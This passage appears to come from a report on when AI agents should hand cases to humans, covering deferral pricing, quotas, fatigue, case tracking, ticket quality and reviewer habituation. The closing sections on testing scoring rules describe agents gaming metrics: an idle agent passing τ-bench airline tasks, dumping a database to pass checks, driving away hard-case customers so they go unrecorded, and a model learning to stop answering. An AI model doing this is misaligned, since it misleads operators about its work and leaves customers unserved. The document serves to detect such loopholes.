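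The researchers measured regret, the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the AI's accuracy from the start. They proved that KL-PBD's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as long as the AI's accuracy at each confidence level isn't too close to the threshold. Otherwise it grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

They then simulated the queue using small Qwen models' real answers to math and medical questions. When the expert finished every case before the next one arrived, accounting for the queue did not help. When the expert was slower, KL-PBD generally beat methods that ignored the queue by a wide margin. An operator with plenty of spare staff can therefore keep a flat fee, at least until demand rises.

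Getting the price right doesn't make up for a bad estimate of the AI's accuracy. On the medical questions, the larger Qwen model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its attempts agreed. A version of the algorithm that used this agreement, uncorrected, as its estimate of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version. It did much better on the mathematical questions, where agreement was a better predictor of accuracy.

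Both BACID and KL-PBD assume the human is always right. If a long queue makes staff hurry, h falls as the delay rises, and the threshold should fall even faster than these algorithms calculate.

### Workload limits

An operator can also limit the number of cases each person gets, instead of putting a price on their time. DeCCaF, a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues, sets this limit for each batch of cases, such as a day's work. A monthly limit wouldn't be enough, because a person could stay within it and still get more cases on some days than they can handle. The operator can change the limits when someone is away, without retraining the system.

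DeCCaF estimates how likely each person is to be right about each case, then searches for the assignment with the most expected right answers. It assigns the whole batch together, which matters when the best people have little time. Suppose a senior and a junior analyst can each take one of two cases. The senior analyst has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and 90% on the second, while the junior analyst has 90% and 60%. Giving the first case to the senior analyst, who is better at it, leaves the second to the junior analyst, for an expected 1.55 right answers. Swapping the cases raises that to 1.8.

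The researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts that a screening model had flagged as possible fraud. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier handled the cases. In some tests each received a tenth of the cases, and in others the shares varied. DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of errors by an average of 8.4%. The main alternative sends each case to the best analyst who still has room. DeCCaF clearly beat it in five of six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. In one typical scenario, where a missed fraud counted as 1 and a false alarm as 0.057, the weighted total per 100 cases was 3.40 with DeCCaF, 3.63 with the alternative and 4.0 with random assignment.

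These tests required each analyst to receive an exact number of cases, so the floor and the ceiling were the same. An operator can turn the number into a maximum instead. (A limit on workload is different from a training budget like the one that DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) propose in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, which reduces how often developers consult experts while they train the system.)

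Alves and colleagues warn that such a system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate then looks worse than everyone else's. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and comparing analysts only on those cases.

### The price inside a quota

An operator that sets a quota on handoffs also sets a price for them, whether or not anyone calculates it. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) studies how to divide cases between people and AI models when each must receive a fixed share. It proves that the best policy subtracts a constant, called a shadow price, from each one's chance of being right and gives the case to whichever has the highest result. If a human may take 20% of cases, the right price is the one at which handing off is worthwhile for exactly 20%.

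The shadow price is unknown at first, so Wu and colleagues estimate it with a running counter for each participant. If the human's share is 20%, the human's counter rises by 0.8 after a handoff and falls by 0.2 when the AI keeps a case, but never below zero. The AI's counter rises by 0.2 when the AI keeps a case and falls by 0.8 after a handoff. The system multiplies each counter by a constant, 0.5 in the main experiments, and subtracts the result from that participant's estimated accuracy.

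This can make the price swing sharply. If both counters start at zero and the system hands off a case, it will hand off the next one only if the human is more than 40 percentage points better than the AI. After one kept case, the required advantage falls to 20 points, and after two it falls to zero. After three, the system hands off a case even if the human is almost 20 points worse. It would therefore treat two dangerous cases in a row very differently. A smaller constant makes the price steadier but lets the human's workload stray further from the target.

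A badly chosen share also causes errors. In a test with two medical-image classifiers, the error rate was about 23% when each received half of the images, which was close to the split the system would have chosen without a quota. Moving away from equal shares added errors because images went to the classifier less suited to them. On bank marketing data, assigning cases 100 at a time worked slightly but consistently better than assigning each on arrival. Batching may suit overnight fraud reviews, but not live chat, where customers can't wait for a batch to fill.

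### When the human gets tired

Handoffs tire people as well as taking up their time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that tracks this fatigue. Its simulated human tires only from handed-off cases, and becomes more accurate over the first few before declining. In one example session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 10 handoffs, drops to 85% by the 75th and levels off near 70%.

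Each handoff therefore causes another hidden loss, because it lowers the human's accuracy on later cases. If the human in the example has already received 75 cases and will receive 25 more, one extra handoff pushes each of those 25 a step further down the accuracy curve. Their combined loss equals the drop in accuracy between 75 cases and 100, which is about 13 percentage points, or 0.13 of a right answer. When the agent would get an easy case right 95% of the time, handing it off can gain at most 0.05 of a right answer, which is less than the loss on the later cases.

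FALCON learns by reinforcement learning, with one point for each right answer. The operator sets the minimum and maximum share of cases that go to the human, such as 55% and 65%. During training, one penalty grows whenever the system hands off too many cases, and another grows whenever it hands off too few. The penalties adjust until the share of handoffs is within these limits.

The table shows results on a set of everyday photographs, with the same fatigue pattern in training and testing. Each score is the combined accuracy of the human and AI, averaged over every division of the work from all human to all AI.

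| Human performance | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON's advantage grew with fatigue, as expected if the advantage comes from tracking the workload. It also came first on patterns it hadn't trained on, by 2.5 to 4.6 points. With a mixture of patterns, it led by 3 points on these photographs and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on three other sets of images.

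The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers generated the human's mistakes from the same kind of curve that FALCON trained on. They also ran a test based on real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON again did best. But they still applied the real curve to simulated answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every case tires their simulated human equally, while a difficult case probably tires a real one more. Their simulated human also doesn't recover during breaks. The limits apply to the average session in training, so they don't guarantee a safe workload on any particular day.

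### Choosing between prices and quotas

A fixed penalty for using human time keeps the agent's standard for handing off the same, but the human's workload varies. A quota keeps the workload steady by changing that standard, which can be dangerous if the agent uses up the quota too early.

Suppose an agent receives 6 hard cases an hour for eight hours, 48 in all, and may hand off at most 40. It gets half of the hard cases right, and the human gets all of them right. If the agent hands off each hard case as it arrives, it reaches the limit after 6 hours and 40 minutes and has to keep the last eight. If a quarter of the hard cases are dangerous, about two of those eight will be. If an ordinary error counts as 1 and an error on a dangerous case counts as 10, the expected harm is 13. If the agent instead keeps eight ordinary hard cases spread over the day, the human's workload is the same and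 the expected harm is 4.

A congestion price can produce this better pattern, but only if the agent assigns a higher error cost to dangerous cases. At the charge of 6 in the earlier table, the threshold is 40% for an ordinary case but still 94% for a case where an error costs ten times as much.

A floor on handoffs can fail on a quiet day. If the agent has 24 hard cases and must hand off at least 40 cases, it can reach the floor by adding 16 easy ones. If the agent gets 95% of easy cases right, those 16 handoffs prevent less than one error on average. They also give staff little practice at difficult work, and that practice is often the reason for having a floor. Under an exact quota, easy cases that arrive early can use up places needed for hard cases later.

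The table shows how an operator could recognise these problems in its records.

| Rule | Failure | Sign in the data | Design that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Too many handoffs at busy times | Waits rise at peaks, but the agent's threshold stays the same | A charge that rises with the queue |
| Ceiling | The agent keeps dangerous cases late in the day | Handoffs stop at the same number each day, and errors on kept cases then rise | Places reserved for dangerous cases |
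| Floor | The agent hands off easy cases to reach the number | Handoffs rise near the deadline, and humans rarely change the agent's answer | A random sample of cases in place of a quota |
| Congestion price | The agent keeps dangerous cases when the queue is long | The share of dangerous cases handed off falls as the queue grows | Error costs that reflect the danger, and a priority queue |

Errors late in the day can also come from tired staff, but fatigue raises the error rate on cases handed to staff, while a ceiling raises it on cases the agent keeps. An operator that reports only the overall error rate can't tell which problem it has. Raising the ceiling helps if the agent is keeping dangerous cases, but if staff are tired, it leads them to make more errors.

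Most services could sensibly combine a congestion price for ordinary cases, some human time reserved for dangerous ones, and a small random sample that goes to humans whatever the price. Nobody has tested this combination in a live service, and the right amount of time to reserve depends on how unevenly the dangerous cases arrive. If dangerous cases alone exceed what the staff can handle, no price or quota will fix the shortage. The agent then needs a safe way to wait, such as freezing a disputed payment until a human is free.

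## Following the case after the handoff

Most scores stop tracking a case once a human takes it over. To find out whether the handoff helped, an operator has to keep the case on the agent's record until the problem is solved. That requires one case number used across all channels, a final outcome, a period during which later failures still count, and a rule for dividing credit and blame.

### One case from first contact to repeat contact

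Suppose a software company's customer has two subscriptions by mistake, pays $60 twice a month, and complains. The table follows the complaint through a chat agent and two human workers.

| Time | Event | What the record should keep |
|---|---|---|
| March 3, 10:00 | The customer reports a double charge in the chat | Case number, account and type of problem |
| March 3, 10:06 | The agent finds two active subscriptions but can't issue refunds, so it hands off | Reason for the handoff, the ticket and the start of the wait |
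| March 3, 10:31 | A worker takes over, refunds $60 and closes the case | A 25-minute wait, the refund and a provisional outcome |
| April 3, 9:15 | The customer phones about another double charge | The same case number, now reopened |
| April 3, 9:25 | A second worker refunds $60 and cancels the extra subscription | Final outcome: solved at the second contact, after 31 days |

The agent's ticket mentioned the double charge but not the second subscription, so the first worker refunded the money without fixing the cause. The company's usual rates would not show this failure. The agent's accuracy is measured only on cases it kept, the first worker gets credit for a quick resolution, and the phone team logs a new problem solved in one contact.

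The phone team can reopen the old case only if its software shares case numbers with the chat. Matching by account alone would join unrelated problems, so the software should also match the type of problem, and staff should check a sample of the matches. The list of outcomes needs to include "unknown", because a customer who never comes back may have given up.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* specifies a record of this kind. In one of its examples, an agent proposes a refund credit above its limit. A reviewer changes the amount and gives a reason, a second reviewer joins the decision, and another agent issues the credit. Weeks later, an auditor can replay every step from a log that allows additions but no deletions. The log records how each human edit differs from the agent's draft, so an auditor can see whether the human changed anything. It also distinguishes an agent that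 declined to decide from one that timed out. The specification is still a draft, but its developers consider it ready for experiments and early pilots.

### How long a failure should count

A 48-hour period, like the one in T-Tech's trial, would miss the second double charge. For billing problems, the period should cover at least one full billing cycle, perhaps 45 days.

A longer follow-up period also counts more unrelated problems as repeat contacts. If 2% of all customers report a billing problem in any 45-day period, a repeat contact rate of 12% probably includes about two percentage points of unrelated problems. Waiting longer also delays bonuses, and delay weakened their effect on the loan officers described earlier. An operator could pay a bonus on the provisional outcome after a week and adjust the next bonus if the case reopens.

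Crash reporting for driver-assistance systems shows why such a period matters. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises, and the driver has to take over when it gives up control. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined sixteen crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, on average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. A rule that counted only crashes with the system on at impact could have left out many of these.

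The document doesn't specify how many of the sixteen crashes had this timing. But the average was below one second, so Autopilot gave up control two seconds or more before impact in at most seven of them.

The timing doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to avoid blame, because a driver's last-moment swerve could produce it too. Manual steering switches off the automatic steering, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, but some may have done so in the last two seconds.

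NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report a serious crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A crash is serious if, for example, someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian. A failed attempt to switch the system on during those 30 seconds also counts as engagement. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order in its current form and said it was planning to write the order into its regulations.

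Under the rule, a crash still counts if the system switched off just before it, whatever the reason. A system could escape the rule only by handing over more than 30 seconds before the crash, which would usually give an attentive driver time to avoid it. Other operators can apply the same principle by setting a counting period longer than the receiving human needs to rescue the case.

A much shorter period would miss some crashes. In 55 crashes that NHTSA analysed, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later, so a five-second rule could have missed up to 12.

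A regulator can count a crash without blaming the system for it. The regulator reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and set aside 377 (39%) because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was inconclusive, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash.

The period is useful only if the operator hears about the failure. For the most part, Tesla's cars sent crash data only when an airbag or a similar device went off, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police report. Under NHTSA's order, companies must also act on what they learn from customers, news reports and lawsuits, and must update a report when important facts change. A chatbot team that never sees phone complaints has the same gap in its data as Tesla had.

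### Dividing credit and blame

One simple rule attributes the whole outcome to whoever handled the case last. In the billing example, the phone worker would get the credit and the agent's incomplete ticket would not affect its score. Another rule scores everyone who handled the case on the same outcome, but then the phone worker would share the blame for a month's delay that ended before the call.

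A fairer rule is to compare each result with the usual result for cases that arrive in the same condition. Suppose workers permanently solve 90% of billing cases when the ticket is complete and 70% when it isn't. An incomplete ticket then lowers the chance of a permanent solution by 20 percentage points, so the operator subtracts 0.2 from the agent's score for each one, even if the worker solves the case. The worker's score is the result (1 for solved, 0 for unsolved) minus the 0.7 that is usual for such tickets.

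In the billing example, the first worker scores −0.7 and the agent −0.2. Together, these scores account for the whole shortfall from the 0.9 expected with a complete ticket. The worker would have scored +0.3 by finding the second subscription without help. A typical worker averages zero even if every ticket is incomplete, so workers don't lose points for receiving badly prepared cases. The agent also has a reason to write a good ticket.

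However, incomplete tickets may come with harder cases, so part of the 20-point gap may not be the agent's fault. An operator could measure the effect of the tickets themselves by having someone complete a random selection of poor ones before they reach the workers. The score for a single case depends heavily on luck, so only averages over many cases should affect pay or training.

### What a ticket should contain

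In ImpasseBench, the test of blocked coding agents described earlier, an agent that handed off had to write a ticket explaining why. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 3,149 of these tickets. It judged 74.1% sufficient for the recipient to start work and the rest partly sufficient. The table compares five of the eight models.

| Model | Blocked runs handed off | Tickets rated sufficient | Sufficient tickets per 100 blocked runs |
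|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 92.1% | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 69.0% | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 76.0% | 62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.0% | 52.7% | 43 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.7% | 86.9% | 17 |

Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro handed off the same number of runs, but 469 of Terra's tickets were sufficient, compared with 351 of Gemini's. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote good tickets but rarely handed off. An operator who counted only handoffs would miss these differences in ticket quality.

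Nearly all the tickets (99.7%) fully described what was blocking the agent, and nearly all made clear what help it needed. But 35.7% left out some details of the agent's progress, such as which changes it had saved or whether it had tested them. Almost every ticket that fell short overall had this fault. Without those details, the recipient has to repeat the agent's work or search its log.

The judge was GPT-5.6 Terra, whose own tickets got the highest ratings. It wasn't told which model had written each ticket, but it may still have given higher ratings to its own style, and the researchers haven't measured how often people agree with its ratings. It also received only the task and the ticket, so it rated how much information a ticket contained, not whether the information was true.

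The rating covered four items, which suit other services too. The last column applies them to the double charge.

| Item | What the recipient needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | What the agent couldn't do, and the evidence | The agent has no permission to issue refunds |
| Progress | Work done, work left and what the agent has checked | It found two charges and two active subscriptions, and has cancelled neither |
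| Request | The exact help needed | Refund $60 and cancel the newer subscription |
| Condition for resuming | A visible sign that the agent can continue | The account shows one subscription |

A customer-service ticket should also include anything the agent has promised, because the customer will expect the worker to honour it.

Software can fill in part of the ticket, as Chen and colleagues' monitor did for Qwen3-Coder-30B. By a strict standard that covered both the evidence and the ticket, 108 of the 510 runs with the monitor produced a handoff ready for a recipient, while none of the 510 runs without it did. The experiment can't measure how much time a better ticket saves, because a script removed the barrier after every handoff, whatever the ticket contained.

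### How people decide after a handoff

A good ticket can't help if the receiving human approves whatever the agent suggests. That reviewer is right as often as the agent, so h equals p in the earlier formula, and the handoff uses human time without preventing any errors.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested what people should be told about an AI's decision to defer. Participants judged whether each of 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all of them. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message about the AI, and 61.9% when the message said only that it had deferred. Showing the AI's prediction didn't help.

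The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI's prediction was wrong on half of them, so it could do little but mislead. In a real queue, the agent's best guess on a deferred case may not be much more reliable. For judgements like these, the ticket should show the evidence and hide the agent's guess until the human has made a first decision.

The message about deferral may be less useful in practice. Participants didn't know that the AI had deferred on every photograph, so the message may have prompted them to look harder at some photographs. A worker whose whole queue consists of handoffs already knows that the AI deferred on every case.

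The low scores are another reason to measure h on the cases people actually receive. In the data the researchers used to design the system, individual volunteers had labelled 96.1% of photographs correctly, although those volunteers were different people and the 80 photographs were an unusual selection.

People may also check less carefully as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

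Yu and colleagues think reviewers were approving out of habit under a growing workload. Their main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rates rose also commented less. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers would have less to correct. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. Reviewers who worked with several agents became more lenient towards three of them by similar amounts, which fits the habit explanation, though all three agents could have improved together.

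The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers left fewer comments, so the increase probably reflects longer queues. An operator therefore shouldn't treat a long gap between handoff and approval as evidence of careful review. The researchers suggest rotating reviewers, giving long runs of approvals a second check, and showing reviewers their approval rates next to the defects that turned up later. The last suggestion requires a record of what happens to each case after approval.

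Too many requests can make people stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with users' files and found that user approval played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often prompts prevent harm, since few users would report a prompt that worked.

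### Blame without control

A reviewer who approves hundreds of actions still has their name on every approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an accident on a human who had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and manage it.

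One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. They had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Newspapers initially blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but argues that blaming them alone hid the mistakes of designers, managers and regulators.

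Experiments suggest that people may hold a human more responsible when the human's partner is an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to imagine a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined being that human, apparently because they saw the AI as less free to choose.

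These were imaginary cases, and other research is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Customers and managers won't always blame the human, but an operator shouldn't rely on their first reaction to divide responsibility.

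People who oversee a system may feel less responsible for the outcome when it gives them no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds to choose from the six, four, two or one actions the software offered. People with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than those with more, but having two options instead of six made no clear difference. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this kind of reject option a pseudo-choice.

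The Tesla crashes only partly fit Elish's idea, because many of the drivers could have reacted. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. But NHTSA also concluded that Autopilot's design didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla issued a recall in December 2023. If the regulator had blamed only the drivers, it would have had no reason to look for a fault in the design.

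The scoring rule for tickets can also protect reviewers from unfair blame. Suppose reviewers with enough time catch 90% of an agent's errors, but those with seven seconds catch 10%. A hurried reviewer who misses an error scores −0.1, because almost everybody in that position would have missed it. The other 0.8 of the shortfall is assigned to whoever set the time limit. To apply the rule, the operator needs a record of how long the reviewer had, what information they saw and which actions were open to them.

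### What human review needs

Human review is most valuable when people can do something the agent can't, such as issuing a refund, or when they make different mistakes from the agent's. On the data used to design the Serengeti system, the AI was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. Choosing the correct answer whenever the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to 99.4%. Reviewing real cases also maintains people's skills and produces data for training the agent, which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving a share of decisions for humans.

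The drone experiment supports the main objection to human review. People did best when the software left them only the safe action, so giving them other options led to errors. But the software in that experiment always identified the safe action correctly. A supervisor who can only confirm a less reliable system's choice can't correct its mistakes. An operator whose software is always right should let it decide and not hold a human responsible for confirming its choices.

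Reviewers need enough time to check each case. If a proper check takes four minutes, one person can review 15 cases an hour. If a manager sends that person 60 an hour, they can check at most 15 properly or glance at all 60. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the operator must slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The operator can also let software approve minor actions that are easy to undo, so that people have time for serious or unusual ones.

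They also need to know what an action will do. For a file operation, the request should show both the command and the files it will change. For a refund, it should show the customer's history and the relevant policy.

Authority means being able to reject the agent's proposal and do something useful instead. The reviewer may need to pause the agent, take away its access to a tool or reverse what it has done. Managers can weaken this authority without changing any permissions, for instance by judging reviewers on cases closed per hour. The first worker in the billing example may have had permission to cancel the extra subscription, but a strict limit on handling time would have discouraged them from looking for it.

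## Testing the scoring rules and auditing for misuse

An operator can find many loopholes in a scoring rule before launch by scoring a few simple policies that nobody would want. If one of them scores at least as well as a sensible policy, the operator should change the rule before basing pay, a contract or a training reward on it. Audits can then look for problems that appear only once the system is in use, including deliberate abuse.

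### Scoring bad policies before launch

The table applies four scoring rules to the hundred-case mix used earlier, in which the agent is right on 95% of the 70 easy cases and 50% of the 30 hard ones. Each handoff counts as a loss of 1 and each error as a loss of 4, and the human is always right. The +1/−1/0 rule adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a handoff, like the reward under which a small model learned to stop answering.

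| Policy | Containment rate | Accuracy on kept cases | +1/−1/0 score | Full-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 81.5% | 63 | 74 |
| Hand off everything | 0% | Undefined | 0 | 100 |
| Hand off the 30 hard cases | 70% | 95% | 63 | 44 |
| Hand off the 30 hard cases and 50 easy ones | 20% | 95% | 18 | 84 |

At these costs the handoff threshold is 75%, so the agent should hand off the hard cases and keep the easy ones. Full-case cost, where lower is better, is the only measure that ranks this policy first without a tie.

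Accuracy on kept cases still can't distinguish between the last two policies, and it is undefined for an agent that keeps no cases. Software that skips blank values would leave this agent out of the ranking, even though it has the highest full-case cost.

The +1/−1/0 rule produces a tie because the agent's 15 right answers on the hard cases cancel its 15 wrong ones. The tie is exact only on average. In a trial with 100 real cases, luck on the hard ones would typically move the score for keeping every case by about five points either way, and an operator could mistake this for a real difference. Giving half a point for each handoff breaks the tie. The four scores become 63, 50, 78 and 58, which gives the same ranking as full-case cost.

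Containment also doesn't depend on which cases the agent hands off. Handing off 30 cases at random gives the same 70% containment rate as handing off the 30 hard ones, but the full-case cost is 82 instead of 44.

In this example, the result for full-case cost doesn't depend much on how bad an error is relative to a handoff. Handing off the 30 hard cases has the lowest full-case cost of the four policies whenever an error is between 2 and 20 times as bad as a handoff. An operator that can't decide between 4 and 8 can therefore still run the test, using both the lowest and the highest plausible figure.

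Full-case cost can also be gamed if customers can disappear from the records. Suppose an agent frustrates the 30 customers with hard cases until they leave, and the operator records neither an error nor a handoff for them. The full-case cost falls to 14, compared with 44 for helping them. The operator should check that every case has a recorded outcome, and should count a customer who gave up as a failure unless there is evidence that the problem was solved. Other policies worth testing include answering every question with a confident guess and telling customers to phone a different number.

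### Passing a benchmark by doing nothing

A bad policy got a good score on τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent that did nothing beat GPT-4o by 38% to 35%. Zhu and colleagues traced the result to impossible requests, which made up 38% of the airline tasks. An agent passed these as long as it left the airline's database unchanged. Doing nothing scored poorly on the retail tasks because only 6% of them were impossible.

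A developer can expose this flaw by reporting scores for possible and impossible tasks separately. The idle agent would score 0% on the possible tasks and 100% on the impossible ones, so readers could see that it isn't competent.

Some other bad policies also did well. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, τ-bench checked whether the agent's reply contained certain text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database. The language model that judged answers in WebArena, which tests agents on websites, accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A".

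A flawed test can also give good agents low scores. In OSWorld's web browser section, changes to real websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, so one leading agent's score was 28 percentage points too low. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves every task, to show that the tasks are possible. For a test of handoffs, this program should hand off wherever a handoff is correct. If it scores below 100%, the test may be penalising correct handoffs.

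The latest release of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, contains more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small models. The paper doesn't specify whether these fixes stop an idle agent from passing, so anyone who relies on the benchmark should test it with an idle agent first.

The same paper describes another way the score can omit failures. By default, τ²-bench excludes runs that crash, even when the agent caused the crash by writing a malformed command. If an agent passes 45 of 100 tasks and crashes on 10, it scores 50% instead of 45%. Wang and colleagues limited this distortion by repeating any evaluation in which more than a tenth of the runs crashed. A stricter rule would be to count crashes caused by the agent as failures and repeat runs in which the simulator caused the crash.

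### Judges and simulated customers

Many tests now use a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded, and the judge may not count a correct handoff as a success. In *MM-tau-p²*, Purwar and Choudhary (2026) tested customer-service agents on telecoms problems. Some customers had a locked SIM card, which only a human could unlock, so the agent was supposed to find the cause and transfer them. Used as judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave contradictory verdicts on similar conversations under identical instructions. In one case the judge rated the transfer appropriate and the task a success, but in another it failed the agent because a human had to finish the job.

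The instructions allowed a transfer only when it was "absolutely necessary". Purwar and Choudhary rewrote them to name a locked SIM card as a valid reason. This settled two of the disputed cases, but three still received split verdicts.

GPT-5 was a more lenient judge than GPT-4.1. It accepted most transfers, including some that should have counted as failures, on the grounds that the agent had tried everything it could. Its pass rates for voice conversations about telecoms were up to 17 percentage points higher. Newer models may judge more consistently, but an operator that changes its judge should rescore some old conversations before comparing results.

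These errors can favour agents that never hand off. Suppose 20 of 100 customers have a locked SIM card. One agent transfers all 20 and solves 60 of the other 80 cases, while a second agent solves 64 of the 80 and transfers no one. Their correct scores are 80 and 64. A judge that fails half of the correct transfers gives the first agent 70, and a judge that fails all of them gives it 60, which is below the second agent's 64.

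A developer can avoid most of this by deciding the right outcome when writing the test. In the benchmark's task list, 11 of the 15 tasks about lost service include a locked SIM card. A program could check whether the agent transferred those customers, leaving the judge to assess things like the quality of the explanation.

The simulated customer also affects the result. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI caller that phones the agent under test with a fixed goal, and it specifies how the caller should respond if the agent offers a transfer. If the scenario forbids a transfer, the caller politely declines and, if the agent can't proceed, ends the call as a failure. If the scenario doesn't forbid it, the caller accepts, waits for the agent to confirm that the transfer is under way, says goodbye and hangs up.

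The wait matters because a caller who agreed to a transfer and immediately hung up would give the agent no chance to make it. Hanging up too early was the simulated caller's most common mistake, occurring in 64% of the 714 runs that a checking model rejected for caller errors. The researchers discarded and repeated the rejected runs, so the agents didn't lose points for them.

These instructions conflict on what happens after a caller who must refuse a transfer does so. One passage tells the caller to end the call on the next turn, while another lets the agent try a different approach first. An agent that offers a transfer too soon could fail under the first instruction and recover under the second. The test also stops once the transfer begins, so it can't measure how long the customer waits or whether the human solves the problem.

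One run per scenario isn't enough. An agent that combined GPT-5.4 with separate speech software met the accuracy standard in 50% of runs. It succeeded at least once in five attempts on 81% of the scenarios, but its estimated chance of succeeding all five times averaged 22%. An operator that tests a difficult handoff once could easily approve an agent that usually gets it wrong.

Judges should also be tested, preferably against people who haven't seen their verdicts. Bogavelli and colleagues compared their judges with expert linguists and found agreement of 0.78 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But for three of the four measures, the linguists saw the verdicts of several candidate judges before giving their own, because people struggled to find subtle faults in long transcripts without help. Seeing those verdicts may have raised the agreement.

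### Auditing kept and handed-off cases

An operator needs to know how both the agent and the human would handle each case, but in service it can find out only whether whichever of them handled the case was right. It doesn't see what the human would have done with a case the agent kept, or what the agent would have answered on a case it handed off.

This can mislead managers. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of the cases it keeps, and staff are right on 85% of the cases they receive. A manager might tell the chatbot to keep more cases because it looks better than the staff, even though the staff receive the harder ones. If the chatbot would get only half of those right, each handoff raises the chance of a right answer by 35 percentage points, well above the 25 needed to justify a handoff when an error is four times as bad as a handoff.

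The operator can fill in the missing half by auditing random samples of both handed-off and kept cases. For each sampled handed-off case, the agent writes the answer it would have given, and the software stores it without sending it to the customer or carrying it out. Staff later compare it with the correct result. For each sampled kept case, a human works out the answer without seeing the agent's. The table shows the average results for three agents on the hundred-case mix.

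| Agent | Right on audited kept cases | Right on audited handed-off cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 81.5% | No cases |
| Hands off the 30 hard cases | 95% | 50% |
| Hands off the 30 hard cases and 50 easy ones | 95% | 78% |

The silent attempts show a difference between the last two agents that a review of kept cases can't. The third agent would have got 78% of its handed-off cases right, but with a perfect human on call it should hand off only cases where its chance of being right is below 75%. An agent that kept everything, however, would have no handed-off cases to audit, so its errors would show up only in the review of kept cases.

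The averages still need breaking down by type of case. If an agent hands off the 30 hard cases and 20 easy ones, it would have got 68% of those 50 right by keeping them. That is below the threshold, so the handoffs look reasonable, even though the agent should have kept the 20 easy cases. An agent that keeps everything gets 81.5% right, which is above the threshold, but it should have handed off the 30 hard cases.

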